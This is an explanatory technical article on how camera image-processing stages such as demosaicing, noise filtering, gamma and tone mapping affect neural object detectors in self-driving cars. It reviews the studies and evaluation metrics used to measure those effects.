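# How camera image processing affects object detection in self-driving cars

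## From camera sensor to object detector: the processing stages

Self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems use cameras to find the vehicles, people, signs and traffic lights around them. An object detector, a neural network, takes in an image and outputs a rectangle around each object, with a class name such as "car" or "pedestrian". Before the image reaches the detector, an image signal processor (ISP), which may be a circuit or a program, usually turns the sensor's measurements into a finished colour picture. The ISP fills in missing colours, reduces noise, compresses the brightness range and sharpens edges, and each step changes the pixels that the detector receives.

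Engineers have mostly chosen ISP settings by looking at the pictures. At first, some automotive cameras showed the driver a picture and others fed driver-assistance software, according to *Overview and Empirical Analysis of ISP Parameter Tuning for Visual Perception* (Yahiaoui, Horgan and colleagues, 2019), a review from the car-parts supplier Valeo. Carmakers then asked for one camera that did both, and engineers set the ISP mostly to suit the driver's picture. *Impact of ISP Tuning on Object Detection* (Molloy, Deegan and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "default ISP" for settings that an expert picks by eye for human viewers.

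### From light to numbers

Light passes through the lens onto the sensor, a grid of photodiodes that convert light into electric charge. Because photodiodes cannot distinguish red light from blue, makers cover the grid with a mosaic of colour filters, called the colour filter array, so that each pixel measures only one colour. The usual arrangement is the Bayer pattern, in which every block of four pixels has one red filter, two green and one blue. *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021) traces this pattern to Bryce Bayer, who proposed it at Kodak in 1975.

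The exposure time sets how long each photodiode collects light. A long exposure helps in the dark, but it blurs moving objects and saturates the pixels that headlamps fall on. Control software sets the exposure for the next frame based on the brightness of the current one, which Yahiaoui and colleagues describe as the only true feedback loop in the ISP. When the sensor is read out, a converter turns each pixel's charge into a whole number.

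This process is harder on roads because a single frame can hold both a dark tunnel wall and the daylight beyond it. Engineers express a sensor's dynamic range, the range of light it can measure, in decibels (dB), where every 20 dB means a factor of ten. Shopovska, Stojkovic and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dynamic-Range Tone Mapping in Intelligent Automotive Systems*, put the typical camera in commercial vehicles at around 70 dB, or about 3,000 to one. High-dynamic-range (HDR) sensors reach 120 dB, a million to one, by merging exposures taken at different settings or by giving each pixel several light-sensitive elements. The merged value needs more bits than the converter supplies. Sony's IMX623 automotive sensor, for example, converts at 12 bits and outputs values of up to 24 bits (Texas Instruments, 2022). Sony's newer IMX828, announced in October 2025, records 8.34 megapixels at up to 45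 frames a second (Sony, 2025). It covers 120 dB while suppressing the flicker of LED lamps and 150 dB when set to prioritize dynamic range.

The sensor chip often does some processing itself. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad et al., 2024), a survey of attacks on car cameras and defences against them, lists the repair of defective pixels, cropping, simple noise reduction and sometimes compression of the brightness range. A serial link then carries the frame to the car's computer as a RAW image, which has one colour per pixel and values that are proportional to light and stored in more than 8 bits each. The ISP usually outputs an sRGB image, which has three colours per pixel, 8 bits for each, and a nonlinear brightness scale.

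### Colour filters that let in more light

Colour filters block light that a camera needs at night. Each filter in a Bayer pattern rejects roughly two-thirds of the light that falls on it, according to *ISETHDR* (2024), a study built on simulated driving scenes. Car sensors therefore often use clear pixels. The RCCB pattern replaces both green filters with clear ones. RCCC has one red pixel and three clear ones, so the camera is almost black-and-white. The red pixel is kept for traffic lights and rear lights (Wikipedia, *Color filter array*). Other patterns use yellow and cyan filters (RYYCy) or keep one green (RCCG).

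Letting in more light reduces colour accuracy. In *Detecting traffic lights with RCCB sensors* (2022), Imatest, which sells image-testing software, describes an image in which the red and yellow lights were indistinguishable because the red channel had saturated. The company could not tell whether the saturation happened at capture or in later processing. Funatsu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Non-RGB color filter options and traffic signal detection capabilities*, report the same difficulty for some of these patterns and propose shifting the edge of the red filter's colour band. Singh, Singh and Singh (2026), in *The GYYCy Color Filter Array*, propose removing the red filter and computing red as the difference between yellow and green.

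It is less clear how much the added light helps a detector. *ISETHDR* simulated a Bayer sensor and one with a clear pixel in each block, trained a separate network to clean up each sensor's images, and ran the same pretrained detector on both. For cars at night, the clear-pixel sensor scored 35 and the Bayer sensor 32, on a 0-to-100 scale explained below. This gain is modest, and a score for cars doesn't measure how well a system can identify the colour of a traffic light.

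The filter also limits the choice of ISP, since the demosaicing circuit has to support the filter's pattern. Arm's *The Future of the AI-Defined Vehicle* lists RCCB, RCCG and RYYCy among the patterns that its Mali-C720AE automotive ISP accepts. It does not list RCCC, which Arm lists for its earlier C71AE and C78AE.

### What each ISP stage does

Demosaicing starts with one colour value per pixel and estimates the two missing ones from neighbouring pixels, so two-thirds of the values in its output are estimates. Poor estimates cause staircase patterns along edges and false colours in fine texture.

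White balance multiplies the red, green and blue values by separate gains so that a grey object comes out grey under any lamp. Colour correction then mixes the three channels to convert the sensor's colours, which vary by model, into a standard colour space; strong correction also amplifies colour noise. Under sodium street lamps, makers usually keep some of the orange cast because drivers expect it, but Yahiaoui and colleagues suggest that removing it might make yellow lane markings stand out to detectors. In 2019 they knew of no study that had tested this.

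Noise reduction smooths a grainy image, usually by averaging each pixel with its neighbours. A common version, the bilateral filter, avoids averaging across edges, but strong settings still remove fine texture.

Tone mapping compresses a wide range of brightness into the few levels of the final image, 256 per colour at 8 bits. The simplest form is the gamma curve, which raises the input to a fixed power, often about 0.45. On a scale from 0 to 1, this maps 0.01 to 0.13 and 0.5 to 0.73, spreading out the shadows and compressing the highlights. Local tone mapping adjusts the contrast of each region separately. Tone mapping is hard to avoid with an HDR sensor because most detectors take 8-bit images, as Shopovska and colleagues note.

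Sharpening strengthens the edges in an image. The usual method subtracts a blurred copy from the original to isolate the edges, multiplies them by a gain and adds the result to the original. Too high a gain creates bright halos around objects and amplifies noise.

Scaling shrinks the image to the size the detector takes. If a frame 3,848 pixels wide shrinks to 640, a distant pedestrian 30 pixels wide ends up 5 pixels wide. Compression, the last stage, reduces the data to store or send, and the common lossy methods do so by discarding fine detail. Compression can affect a detector even in a car that never compresses its live images, because the images in public training sets have generally already gone through an ISP and compression.

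### Why the order matters

Swapping two stages changes the result even when their settings stay the same. For two neighbouring pixels with values 0 and 0.2, averaging them and then applying the gamma curve gives 0.35, while applying the curve first and then averaging gives 0.24.

Noise reduction and demosaicing are the best-studied pair of processing stages. Many engineers reduce noise first, because most noise filters rely on the noise being independent from pixel to pixel. Sensor noise is independent, but demosaicing spreads each pixel's error to its neighbours, which makes the noise correlated. Guo, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *How to Best Combine Demosaicing and Denoising?*, found that demosaicing first works better at moderate noise. The noise-first method they compared it with had to split the mosaic into half-size images, which lost detail and left checkerboard patterns. Demosaicing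 first avoided both problems, provided that the noise filter was set for noise 1.5 times as strong as the sensor's. At high noise, partly reducing the noise, demosaicing, and then reducing the noise again did moderately better. The researchers scored how close each result was to a clean original, so their findings don't settle which order is best for object detection.

*POS-ISP* (Won, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that proposes sequences of standard ISP stages, runs them on RAW images and favours those that most reduce the errors of an already trained detector. The best sequences for detection tended to place contrast and sharpening early, whereas the best for attractive pictures gave priority to exposure and tone. Few carmakers can apply this directly, because chip manufacturers normally build the order into silicon or firmware, and the engineer who receives the chip can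 adjust only the settings of each stage.

### Closed hardware and two audiences

Even those settings are hard to reason about, because hardware ISPs typically expose them as numbered registers with little information about the algorithms behind them. Molloy and colleagues count tens to hundreds of adjustable parameters per ISP, and Yahiaoui and colleagues estimate that the possible combinations can exceed 10<sup>20</sup>. Engineers also cannot always rerun the processing on other hardware. In *Raw12 to RGB for IMX623 and IMX728*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, puneeth.nekkundi asked how to convert recorded RAW images outside the company's chip, and the reply was that NVIDIA has no software version of the ISP for that. Arm does license a software model of its ISP, which developers can use to tune the settings automatically.

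When a single ISP feeds both a display and a detector, its processing has to compromise between the two. Newer chips can process the image separately for each. Texas Instruments (2021) describes a car processor that simultaneously produces an 8-bit picture for people and a separate output for machine vision, and Arm's C720AE has parallel pipelines for the same purpose. In the forum thread *What is the difference between ISP0 and ISP1 on nvsipl_camera?*, kmyang reports that NVIDIA's sample program produced one clear output and one very dim one. A reply explains that the first output is usually for human viewing and the second for machine vision.

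Sony (2024) moved the split into the sensor with the ISX038, which outputs "RAW" images for detection and a second stream for displays and recording. Sony defines RAW here as an image for recognition by a computer and says the chip has a dedicated ISP for it. Images labeled "RAW" on a data sheet can therefore already be processed, so anyone who plans to feed them to a detector should ask the supplier which processing steps have been applied.

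Separate ISPs do not remove every conflict, because both work from the same exposure. Yahiaoui and colleagues stress that one master has to control that exposure, so someone must decide whether the display or the detector takes priority. Sony's IMX828 may ease this restriction, because it has a capture mode, developed with the driver-assistance chip maker Mobileye, that continuously records two kinds of HDR image with different exposures.

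### How to score a detector

A detector attaches a confidence value between 0 and 1 to every box. Testers compare these boxes with boxes people have drawn around the real objects, and measure the match by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the right size but 8 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 32 × 100 = 3,200 pixels and together cover 4,800, so the IoU is 0.67. For a pedestrian 16 pixels wide, the same 8-pixel error gives an IoU of only 0.33.

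Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it found. Accepting lower-confidence boxes raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the confidence threshold varies, on a scale from 0 to 100. AP50 counts a box as correct if its IoU is above 50%. AP50–95 averages AP over ten IoU thresholds from 50% to 95%. mAP is the mean AP over all object classes.

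Here is a test with four real pedestrians, for which the detector outputs four boxes.

| Confidence | IoU with a real pedestrian | Correct at 50%? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.92 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Precision is 1.00 over the first half of the recall scale and 0.75 over the next quarter. The last quarter counts as zero because the detector never found the fourth pedestrian. AP50 is therefore 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69, or 69 points. Fewer boxes count as correct as the overlap threshold rises, so AP50–95 is only 45 points.

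Suppose stronger noise reduction makes the detector miss the pedestrian in the bottom row. AP50 falls from 69 to 50, and AP50–95 falls from 45 to 37.5. If the filter instead only makes the top box looser, lowering its IoU from 0.92 to 0.72, AP50 stays at 69 while AP50–95 falls to 34. A drop in AP50–95 alone can therefore mean looser boxes with no additional misses, and for a car, missing a pedestrian is usually the more serious error.

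Distant objects need a separate score. *Real-time Object Detection and Associated Hardware Accelerators Targeting Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) explains that cars carry front cameras with different fields of view because detection may fail when an object covers only a few pixels. COCO, a widely used public benchmark of labelled photographs, has a separate AP for objects smaller than 32 × 32 pixels. Molloy and colleagues raised this limit to 150 × 150 for their higher-resolution images and compared two detectors under the default ISP. YOLOv5m beat Faster R-CNN by 8.9 points on AP50, but on small objects it scored 13.7 to Faster R-CNN's 16.7.

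### Two questions about any setting

An ISP setting that lowers a fixed detector's accuracy may not lower it after retraining. A detector trained on ordinary images may lose accuracy on a new ISP's output merely because the images look unfamiliar. Yahiaoui and colleagues warn that this can happen when a team retunes the ISP after finishing the vision software. Retraining the detector on the new ISP's output removes this unfamiliarity, but it cannot bring back a traffic light's colour once the red channel has saturated, or a pedestrian's outline once a filter has blurred it away.

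## How to measure what an ISP setting does to detection

To find out whether an ISP setting helps or harms a detector, an engineer changes only that setting and scores the detector again. This requires RAW images because a finished photograph has already been processed by an ISP. Molloy and colleagues tested eight ISP stages this way with 14 fixed detectors, so their results apply to retuning the ISP without changing the detector.

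### Collecting and labelling RAW frames

In 2023 the researchers knew of only one public set of RAW images with labelled objects, PASCALRAW. It holds 4,259 daytime photographs with about 1.5 objects each. None of these objects is small by COCO's definition, compared with 41% of the objects in COCO. All the detectors scored far higher on PASCALRAW than on COCO. An ISP setting that does little harm to detection on such easy images could still do more harm on a crowded street.

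Some researchers avoid the shortage of RAW images by running finished photographs backwards through a model of an ISP to produce "pseudo-RAW" images. Molloy and colleagues warn that these only approximate the sensor's readings. The reversal cannot restore information the ISP discarded, and it does not account for the traces left by sharpening and compression.

They therefore recorded their own frames in a car park with two Canon 600D cameras and a Lumix S1. One Canon was on a moving vehicle, and the other two cameras were on tripods. Ten people travelled along planned paths, changing clothes and routes to add variety. The cameras took one RAW frame per second, slow enough for each frame to differ clearly from the one before. The final set has 580 frames and 8,156 labelled objects (5,117 cars, 2,435 people and 604 bicycles), or about 14 objects per frame. The detectors scored about as well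 on these frames as on COCO.

Researchers now have more options, including *RAWDet-7* (Fatima, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026), which has about 25,000 RAW images for training and 7,600 for testing. They can also simulate images. In *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection*, Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019) generated about 5,000 city scenes and computed how a given lens and sensor would record them. The software labels each pixel with its object and distance, so nobody has to draw boxes. Researchers can also test many camera designs on the same scene, which is impossible with real traffic.

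People have to draw the boxes on real frames, and they need a processed image to look at. Molloy and colleagues labelled the full-resolution output of the default ISP, which can favour the default. If a different tone curve reveals a pedestrian in a shadow that the annotator could not see, the detector's correct box counts as a false alarm. The effect was probably small in bright daylight, but it could matter at night. Labelling rules can also change the scores. When Liu and colleagues dropped cars too small for a person to recognise, they removed 24% of the cars in their data and the detector's scores rose. A careful annotator would look at several versions of each frame, including a strongly brightened one.

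### Changing one setting at a time

The researchers processed the frames with openISP, an open-source program that runs the usual ISP stages in software. Unlike a hardware ISP, it lets the user read the algorithm behind every setting and change the setting in steps of any size. Starting from each camera model's own default ISP, the researchers changed one stage at a time, in small steps at first and larger steps towards the extremes.

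The table gives the ranges, with the stages in order of harm, worst first, as Molloy and colleagues ranked them across all detectors.

| Stage | What they varied | Lowest | Default | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | gain around the middle brightness | not published | not published | not published |
| Sharpening | gain on the edges | 0 | 384 | 2,048 |
| Noise filter | spread of the blur | 0.3 | 0.4 | 72 |
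| Gamma | exponent of the curve | 0.1 | 0.45 | 2.0 |
| Hue | rotation of all colours | 0° | 0° | 300° |
| Saturation | strength of colour | none | 1× | 4× |
| Local tone mapping | limit on the contrast boost | 0 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Demosaicing | choice of four algorithms | – | Malvar | – |

Some of these extremes are far beyond what a carmaker would ship. A gamma exponent of 0.1 turns a dark value of 0.01 into 0.63, which washes out the shadows. An exponent of 2.0 turns the same value into 0.0001, which is black in an 8-bit image. Car cameras rarely have a hue control. The researchers rotated hue to imitate incorrect white balance, and a rotation of 180° turns red into cyan.

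For the noise filter and the sharpener, they changed several settings at once. The noise filter's second spread, which sets how strong an edge must be to survive the blur, rose from 0.5 to 72 as well. Both stages therefore ranged from no visible effect to severe blurring or obvious oversharpening, and the results don't show the separate effect of each setting within a stage.

Changing one stage at a time keeps the number of tests manageable. Eight stages with ten values each require 80 tests, while testing every combination would require 100 million. However, changing one stage at a time cannot show how stages interact. For example, strong sharpening may do little harm after a strong noise filter but a lot without one, because sharpening amplifies any remaining noise. Molloy and colleagues list testing these interactions as future work.

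For each setting, a script processed all 580 frames, ran the detectors and compared their boxes with the labels. The 14 detectors ranged from 1.9 million to 86.7 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They included Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them, and several versions of YOLO, which does both in one pass. They also included RT-DETR, which uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. All 14 were trained on ordinary photographs from COCO. The researchers published their code but could not release the frames for data protection reasons, so others cannot repeat the exact test.

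### What the sweep found

Scores fell gradually as the settings moved away from the default, so a small retuning in daylight is unlikely to lower a fixed detector's scores much.

The ranking in the table averages over the whole sweep, and the order is different for small adjustments. Contrast, gamma and saturation caused the largest losses near the default, although gamma and saturation rank only fourth and sixth overall. Saturation therefore matters more for a modest change than its rank suggests. Molloy and colleagues' published table of ranges has no row for contrast, the worst-ranked stage, so readers cannot check how far it was adjusted.

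Three detectors that start with the same network, ResNet50 with a feature pyramid, lost accuracy fastest as the noise filter grew stronger. RT-DETR scored about the same as YOLOv5m near the default settings but kept more of its accuracy at extreme ones. A ranking of settings measured on one detector may therefore not hold for another.

Two of the weakest detectors, both of which take low-resolution images, sometimes improved when the researchers changed gamma, saturation or local tone mapping. The graphs that compare detectors show each change as a percentage of the detector's own default score. This can mislead, because a one-point gain is 10% for a detector that scores 10 but only 2% for one that scores 50. It's better to report the change in both points and percent.

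### Small and distant objects

Detection accuracy fell sooner and, at extreme settings, further for small objects than for the full set of objects. Faster R-CNN was more accurate than YOLOv5m on small objects under the default ISP, but changes to the noise filter, saturation or contrast removed or reversed that lead. Someone who compared the two detectors only at the default would choose Faster R-CNN for distant pedestrians, which could be the wrong choice after the ISP changes.

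An object's size in pixels stands in for its distance, but a car maker usually wants a result in metres, which is easier to compare with a braking distance than a change in average precision (AP) is. Liu and colleagues calculated AP separately for cars in each 10-metre band and reported the distance at which it fell to 50, which they call OD50. It ranged from 55 to 110 metres depending on the size of the sensor's pixels. In *Same Scene, Different Pipeline*, Vijayakumar, Brophy and colleagues (2026) scored detection in real night-time images in five distance bands up to 75 metres.

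### Sorting the errors

AP merges very different failures into a single number. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that sorts a detector's failures into six types and measures how much each type lowers AP. It treats an IoU of 0.5 as the minimum for a good box and an IoU below 0.1 as no real overlap.

| Error | What went wrong | How TIDE repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | good box, wrong class | corrects the class |
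| Localisation | right class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | moves the box onto the object |
| Both | wrong class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | deletes the box |
| Duplicate | second box on an object already found | deletes the box |
| Background | a box where there is no object | deletes the box |
| Missed | an object with no box that explains the failure | leaves the object out of the count |

The effect of an error type is the number of points AP gains when the tool repairs only that type. In the earlier test with four pedestrians, the detector found three, drew one false box and reached an AP50 of 69. If the tool leaves out the pedestrian that the detector never found, AP50 rises to 92, so missed objects lower AP50 by 23 points. If it deletes the false box instead, AP50 rises to 75, so background errors lower it by 6 points.

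The two losses add up to 29 points, although the detector is 31 points short of a perfect score. Repairing one error changes how much the next repair gains. Once the missed pedestrian is removed from the count, deleting the false box would gain 8 points instead of 6. Bolya and colleagues found that COCO's analysis code, which repairs errors one after another, greatly exaggerated background errors because it repaired them late. Their tool measures each repair against the original score.

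Molloy and colleagues used TIDE to measure how detection errors changed as they strengthened the noise filter. For YOLOv5m, the average precision lost to missed objects rose from 17.8 to 21 points, and the other error types hardly changed. For Faster R-CNN, it rose from 24.7 to 39.7 points, while localisation and background errors fell slightly. They probably fell because an object the detector now misses cannot have a badly placed box. The filter blurred away people and cars that the detectors had previously found.

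TIDE does not explain why a detector missed an object. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) makes this criticism and attributes many of the failures that TIDE labels as localisation errors to the part of the detector that assigns classes. An engineer can use TIDE to compare two ISP settings, but should look at the missed objects before deciding what to fix.

### Why confidence is a poor alarm

A detector's average confidence is not a reliable sign of how well it is detecting objects on the road, where there are no labels to check its boxes against. Molloy and colleagues averaged the confidence of every box that scored above 1%, and found that the average rose for both YOLOv5m and Faster R-CNN as the noise filter blurred the images and the detectors missed more objects.

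They suspect that the blur removed the difficult objects first. Suppose a detector finds five pedestrians with confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, an average of 0.62. If blur makes it miss the last two and lowers the other three confidences by 0.05 each, the average rises to 0.82 even though detection has become worse.

A monitor that tracks average confidence would therefore show an improvement in this situation. The evidence covers two fixed detectors and one kind of damage, and other faults may well lower confidence. But average confidence can rise with something as ordinary as blur, so it is a bad basis for a safety decision. During development, when labels are available, recall at the confidence threshold the car will use is a more direct check.

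When labels are scarce, engineers can also compare a detector's boxes under the old and new settings. *Image Quality Assessment for Machines* (Wang, Zhang and Lin, 2025) calls this agreement "consistency" and scores it separately from accuracy. Consistency needs no labels, and it would have dropped when the pedestrians vanished. However, it would also drop if a new setting helped the detector find more people, because it treats the old setting's mistakes as correct.

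### How far the results carry

The conditions in the car park explain some of the ranking. The tests took place in daylight, at 17,500 to 74,000 lux, and the cameras used their lowest-noise sensitivity setting, ISO 100. There was little noise to remove, so stronger filtering could do almost nothing except blur the image. The range of filter strengths was also lopsided, because the default was already very light. Its spread of 0.4 pixels gives a neighbouring pixel only about 4% of the central pixel's weight in the usual blur formula. The noise filter's third place in the ranking therefore means that heavy smoothing harms detection in good light, but it doesn't show how much filtering a camera needs on an unlit road.

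The ranges also affect every other position in the table. The noise filter would probably have ranked lower if the researchers had stopped it at a spread of 2 instead of 72. The stages have no common unit, so there is no way to tell whether a gamma of 2.0 is as far from the default as four times the normal saturation. Researchers could compare the stages more fairly by sweeping each one over the settings a competent engineer might choose and publishing those limits.

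The cameras were also consumer models, without the HDR merging and heavy tone mapping that automotive cameras need. The 8,156 objects vary less than one might expect, because the same ten people and the same cars appear repeatedly in one car park. To judge whether a difference of one or two points is real, a team could recalculate the scores many times on random selections of whole recordings. Selecting single frames at random would make the result look more certain than it is.

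Molloy and colleagues did not retrain the detectors for each setting in the sweep, although they did train one detector on varied ISP output as a separate test. Retraining takes a lot of computation. Vijayakumar and colleagues did it for night-time images and trained 92 models, one for each combination of four detectors with 21 ISP settings and two kinds of nearly unprocessed input. They found that saturation mattered most and gamma had almost no effect, which differs from Molloy and colleagues' ranking.

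### Can image-quality measures replace the test?

Collecting and labelling RAW frames takes months, while a laboratory can photograph a test chart in minutes. A chart measurement that predicted detection performance would save a lot of work.

The most common candidate is MTF50, a measure of sharpness. It is the finest pattern of light and dark stripes, in cycles per pixel, that the camera still records with at least half of the original contrast. In *SS-SFR* (2024), blurring simulated driving images cut MTF50 from 0.245 to 0.119, which means the stripes had to be about twice as wide to keep half their contrast. Yet the scores of three detectors varied by no more than 0.58%, 1.45% and 1.93%. *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) reported a similar pattern in experiments on satellite images, where very low sharpness harmed detection but moderate changes had no proportional effect. MTF50 may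 be useful for finding the minimum sharpness below which detection suffers, but it is a weak guide for choosing between two reasonably sharp settings.

In *ISP Tuning for Improved Image Quality in Machine Vision*, Geever, Brophy and colleagues (2024) compared MTF50 with contrast transfer accuracy (CTA), a newer measure of how faithfully a camera reproduces differences in brightness. For some detectors, AP50–95 rose with MTF50. CTA was a less reliable guide to detection performance. Adding noise and adding sharpening gave similar CTA scores but different detection scores, and scenes with nearly equal CTA could have very different detection results.

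Some of the same researchers have since reported a stronger candidate, Shannon information capacity. In communications theory, capacity equals bandwidth × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + signal/noise). For a camera, bandwidth is roughly the range of detail that gets through, so capacity combines sharpness and noise in one number, measured in bits per pixel. In *Information Capacity as a Predictor of Perception Performance*, Geever, Brophy and colleagues (2026) simulated a chart of people and cars, degraded it and ran several detectors on it. For YOLOv10m, knowing the information capacity reduced the uncertainty about accuracy by 1.66 bits, compared with 0.49 bits for MTF50. Accuracy stayed roughly constant above 0.25 bits per pixel.

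The comparison favored measures that include signal strength over MTF50. The researchers varied contrast as well as blur, but MTF50 measures contrast relative to the camera's response to coarse detail, so making the whole chart paler barely changes it. One of the researchers, Norman Koren, founded Imatest, whose software measures information capacity. An earlier account of this work, Imatest's *Validating Information Metrics Correlation with Object Detection* (2025), used the detector's average confidence as its measure of success, which Molloy and colleagues had shown can rise as detection gets worse. The 2026 paper uses accuracy, which is a better test, but nobody has yet shown the same result with real cameras on real roads.

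Wang and colleagues found that image quality measures built to match human opinion could not adequately predict how well vision models perform. They degraded 10,000 images in 250 ways each and recorded how 75 models responded. A predictor they trained on those responses did better, but it still struggled with subtle distortions, the kind that a small change to an ISP produces. Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about human-based measures. Their detectors worked well on images that photographers would reject, with extreme gamma values or no processing at all, when trained on such images.

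### The IEEE standard for automotive image quality

The industry now has an agreed way to take the chart measurements. The IEEE Standards Association set up the P2020 working group because carmakers and their suppliers had no consistent method for measuring the image quality of car cameras, whether the images were for people or for computer vision. The project began in 2016, and the standard, IEEE 2020-2024, came out on 21 March 2025 (IEEE, 2025).

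Imatest's *IEEE 2020* lists the standard's seven subjects: flare, geometric calibration, noise, dynamic range, sharpness, flicker and contrast. The contrast part includes CTA and a ratio that compares the average contrast a camera measures with how much that contrast varies. Image Engineering, another test equipment maker that helped write the standard, explains in *IEEE-2020* that the group created CTA and a flicker measure because older photographic standards had nothing suitable for driver assistance.

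The group hoped for measures that predict how well a camera suits its task. CTA was first called contrast detection probability, and *Contrast detection probability* (2019) describes it as the most important indicator the group was working on, with object recognition among its intended uses. The comparison by Geever and colleagues directly tests that hope, although they used the draft standard, and CTA was the weaker of the two measures they tried.

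The standard is still useful for IEEE's stated purpose of letting manufacturers, integrators and suppliers compare cameras with the same tests. An engineer can use it to write a specification or to catch a lens with too much flare. But choosing a gamma curve or a noise filter for a detector requires running the detector on labelled frames.

IEEE has authorised a new P2020 project that will also consider how installing a camera in a vehicle and the system's behaviour in motion affect image quality. Imatest is leading an effort to include information capacity in a separate international standard, ISO 23654, which was still at the proposal stage in mid-2025.

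## Why studies of the same stage disagree

Published studies disagree about which ISP stages matter. *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (Buckler, Jayasuriya and Sampson, 2017) found that only demosaicing and gamma significantly affected nearly all the vision programs tested. *ISP4ML* (Hansen, Vilkin and colleagues, 2019) measured the largest gain from tone mapping. Liu and colleagues bypassed the ISP entirely and saw no significant loss in daylight. Molloy and colleagues ranked contrast first and demosaicing last.

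Much of the disagreement comes from two differences in method. Some studies trained the network on the changed images, while others kept it fixed. The RAW images also came either from a real sensor or from a program that runs an ISP backwards on finished photographs.

| Study | Source of the RAW images | Networks | Training for each pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buckler and colleagues | reversed ISP | four classifiers and one detector | continued from networks trained on ordinary images |
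| Hansen and colleagues | reversed ISP with simulated HDR | image classifiers | yes |
| Liu and colleagues | computed from 3D street scenes | one car detector | yes, from scratch |
| Molloy and colleagues | real cameras | 14 detectors | none |

### From switching stages off to training from scratch

Buckler and colleagues wanted to save a phone's battery by skipping the ISP stages that vision software does not need. Labelled RAW images were scarce, so they wrote a program, CRIP, that turns finished images back into approximate RAW and then applies whichever stages the user selects. In a test on a colour chart, the reconstructed pixels differed from those in the camera's own RAW file by about 1% on average.

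One study tested five neural networks, including the detector Faster R-CNN, and three older programs that follow hand-written rules. In one experiment, the researchers switched off a single stage and left the rest on. In another, they switched on only one stage. Each time, they continued training the networks on the new images.

Skipping the colour stages made little difference. ResNet44, an image classifier, got 6.3% of images wrong with the full pipeline and 6.6% without gamut mapping, the stage that fits colours into a display's range. With only demosaicing and gamma, it got 7.2% wrong. The older programs could not adapt by retraining, and one that rebuilds 3D scenes from photographs failed completely without gamma. Molloy and colleagues reviewed this work and put Faster R-CNN's loss at 10% when either demosaicing or gamma was off.

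Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Ten training runs of the face-recognition network on the same original images gave error rates from 8.22% to 10.35%.

Demosaicing probably ranks so differently in the two studies because the researchers changed different things. Buckler and colleagues removed the stage, leaving a mosaic in which neighbouring pixels record different colours, while Molloy and colleagues switched between four demosaicing algorithms. Buckler and colleagues also tried three crude substitutes, which all gave similar error rates. One of these, merging each block of four pixels into one, was only slightly worse than proper demosaicing. The two results are compatible, since networks designed for ordinary images may need three colours per pixel without being sensitive to how the ISP fills them in.

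Hansen and colleagues asked whether vision systems need an ISP. Most of them worked at Arm, which sells ISP designs. They converted ImageNet, more than a million labelled photographs, into simulated RAW images. The conversion also stretched the brightness range to imitate high-contrast scenes and merged three simulated exposures. They then trained MobileNets, small classifiers for devices with little computing power, on the RAW images and on the same images after an ISP had processed them.

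Using the ISP's output raised accuracy by 4.6 to 12.2 points, averaging 7.0. Tone mapping accounted for 5.8 of those points and noise reduction for less than 0.3. Larger networks lost less accuracy without an ISP, with ResNet-50 losing 3.6 points and ResNet-101 losing 2.3. These figures are for image classification. A detector must also locate objects, many of them small, so they do not apply directly to detection.

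To check the simulation, the researchers photographed 50 objects with a real sensor and tested the trained networks on 4,000 RAW images. They reported that the ISP improved scores by an average of 5.0 points, 3.1 of them from tone mapping. The networks named the object correctly at most 15% of the time. In the scores listed for the four MobileNets, the average ISP advantage is 2.8 points when only the first guess counts and 6.4 when any of five guesses counts. On first guesses, one of the four did better without the ISP. The real images therefore support the direction of the simulated result but not its exact size.

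Liu and colleagues trained Mask R-CNN from scratch to detect cars for each pipeline, using 3,000 simulated street scenes each time. One detector was trained on the sensor's unprocessed mosaic and another on sRGB images. Two more were trained on images with unusual gamma settings, one with a fixed exponent of 0.1 and the other with an exponent chosen for each image to bring its average brightness to 20% of the sensor's output range. These detectors all found cars about equally well.

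They attributed the disagreement with Buckler and colleagues to the earlier team's use of networks already trained on ordinary images. The difference in brightness range may also have mattered. The simulated street scenes typically had a range of about 500 to 1, and the exposure software kept the cars within what the sensor could record. Hansen and colleagues deliberately created a wider range, which leaves most pixel values close to black.

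### What a reversed ISP cannot restore

A finished photograph has lost some of what the sensor measured. If a white van and the headlamp beside it are both stored as 255, the highest 8-bit value, no formula can recover which was brighter or by how much.

Rounding to 8 bits also merges different sensor values. With a gamma of 0.45, the two brightest 8-bit levels, 254 and 255, correspond to 12-bit sensor values about 36 apart, and reversing the ISP cannot recover the values in between. Dark values lose less precision because the gamma curve spreads them out, but with a 24-bit HDR sensor, even the first step above black covers about 75 sensor values. Because of this lost precision, Buckler and colleagues published results only for 8 bits or fewer.

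JPEG's lossy compression simplifies each block of 8 × 8 pixels separately, which can leave visible edges between blocks. Programs that reverse the ISP treat these edges, and any halos from sharpening, as if the sensor had recorded them. The original noise is also gone, so they add artificial noise in its place. White balance and tone mapping are hard to undo too, because the ISP often chooses their settings from statistics of the original frame, as Hansen and colleagues point out.

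These losses bias a comparison between RAW and sRGB against RAW. A program computes the simulated RAW image from a finished photograph, so the result can't contain anything about the scene that the photograph lacks. If real RAW images help a detector by preserving detail around headlamps, researchers who use a reversed ISP can't observe that benefit. They can still learn whether dark, crowded pixel values hurt a network's accuracy, and the tone-mapping gain in *ISP4ML* is best understood as evidence that they do. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by computing the light in 3D scenes instead of reversing a photograph, although the scenes may be unrealistic.

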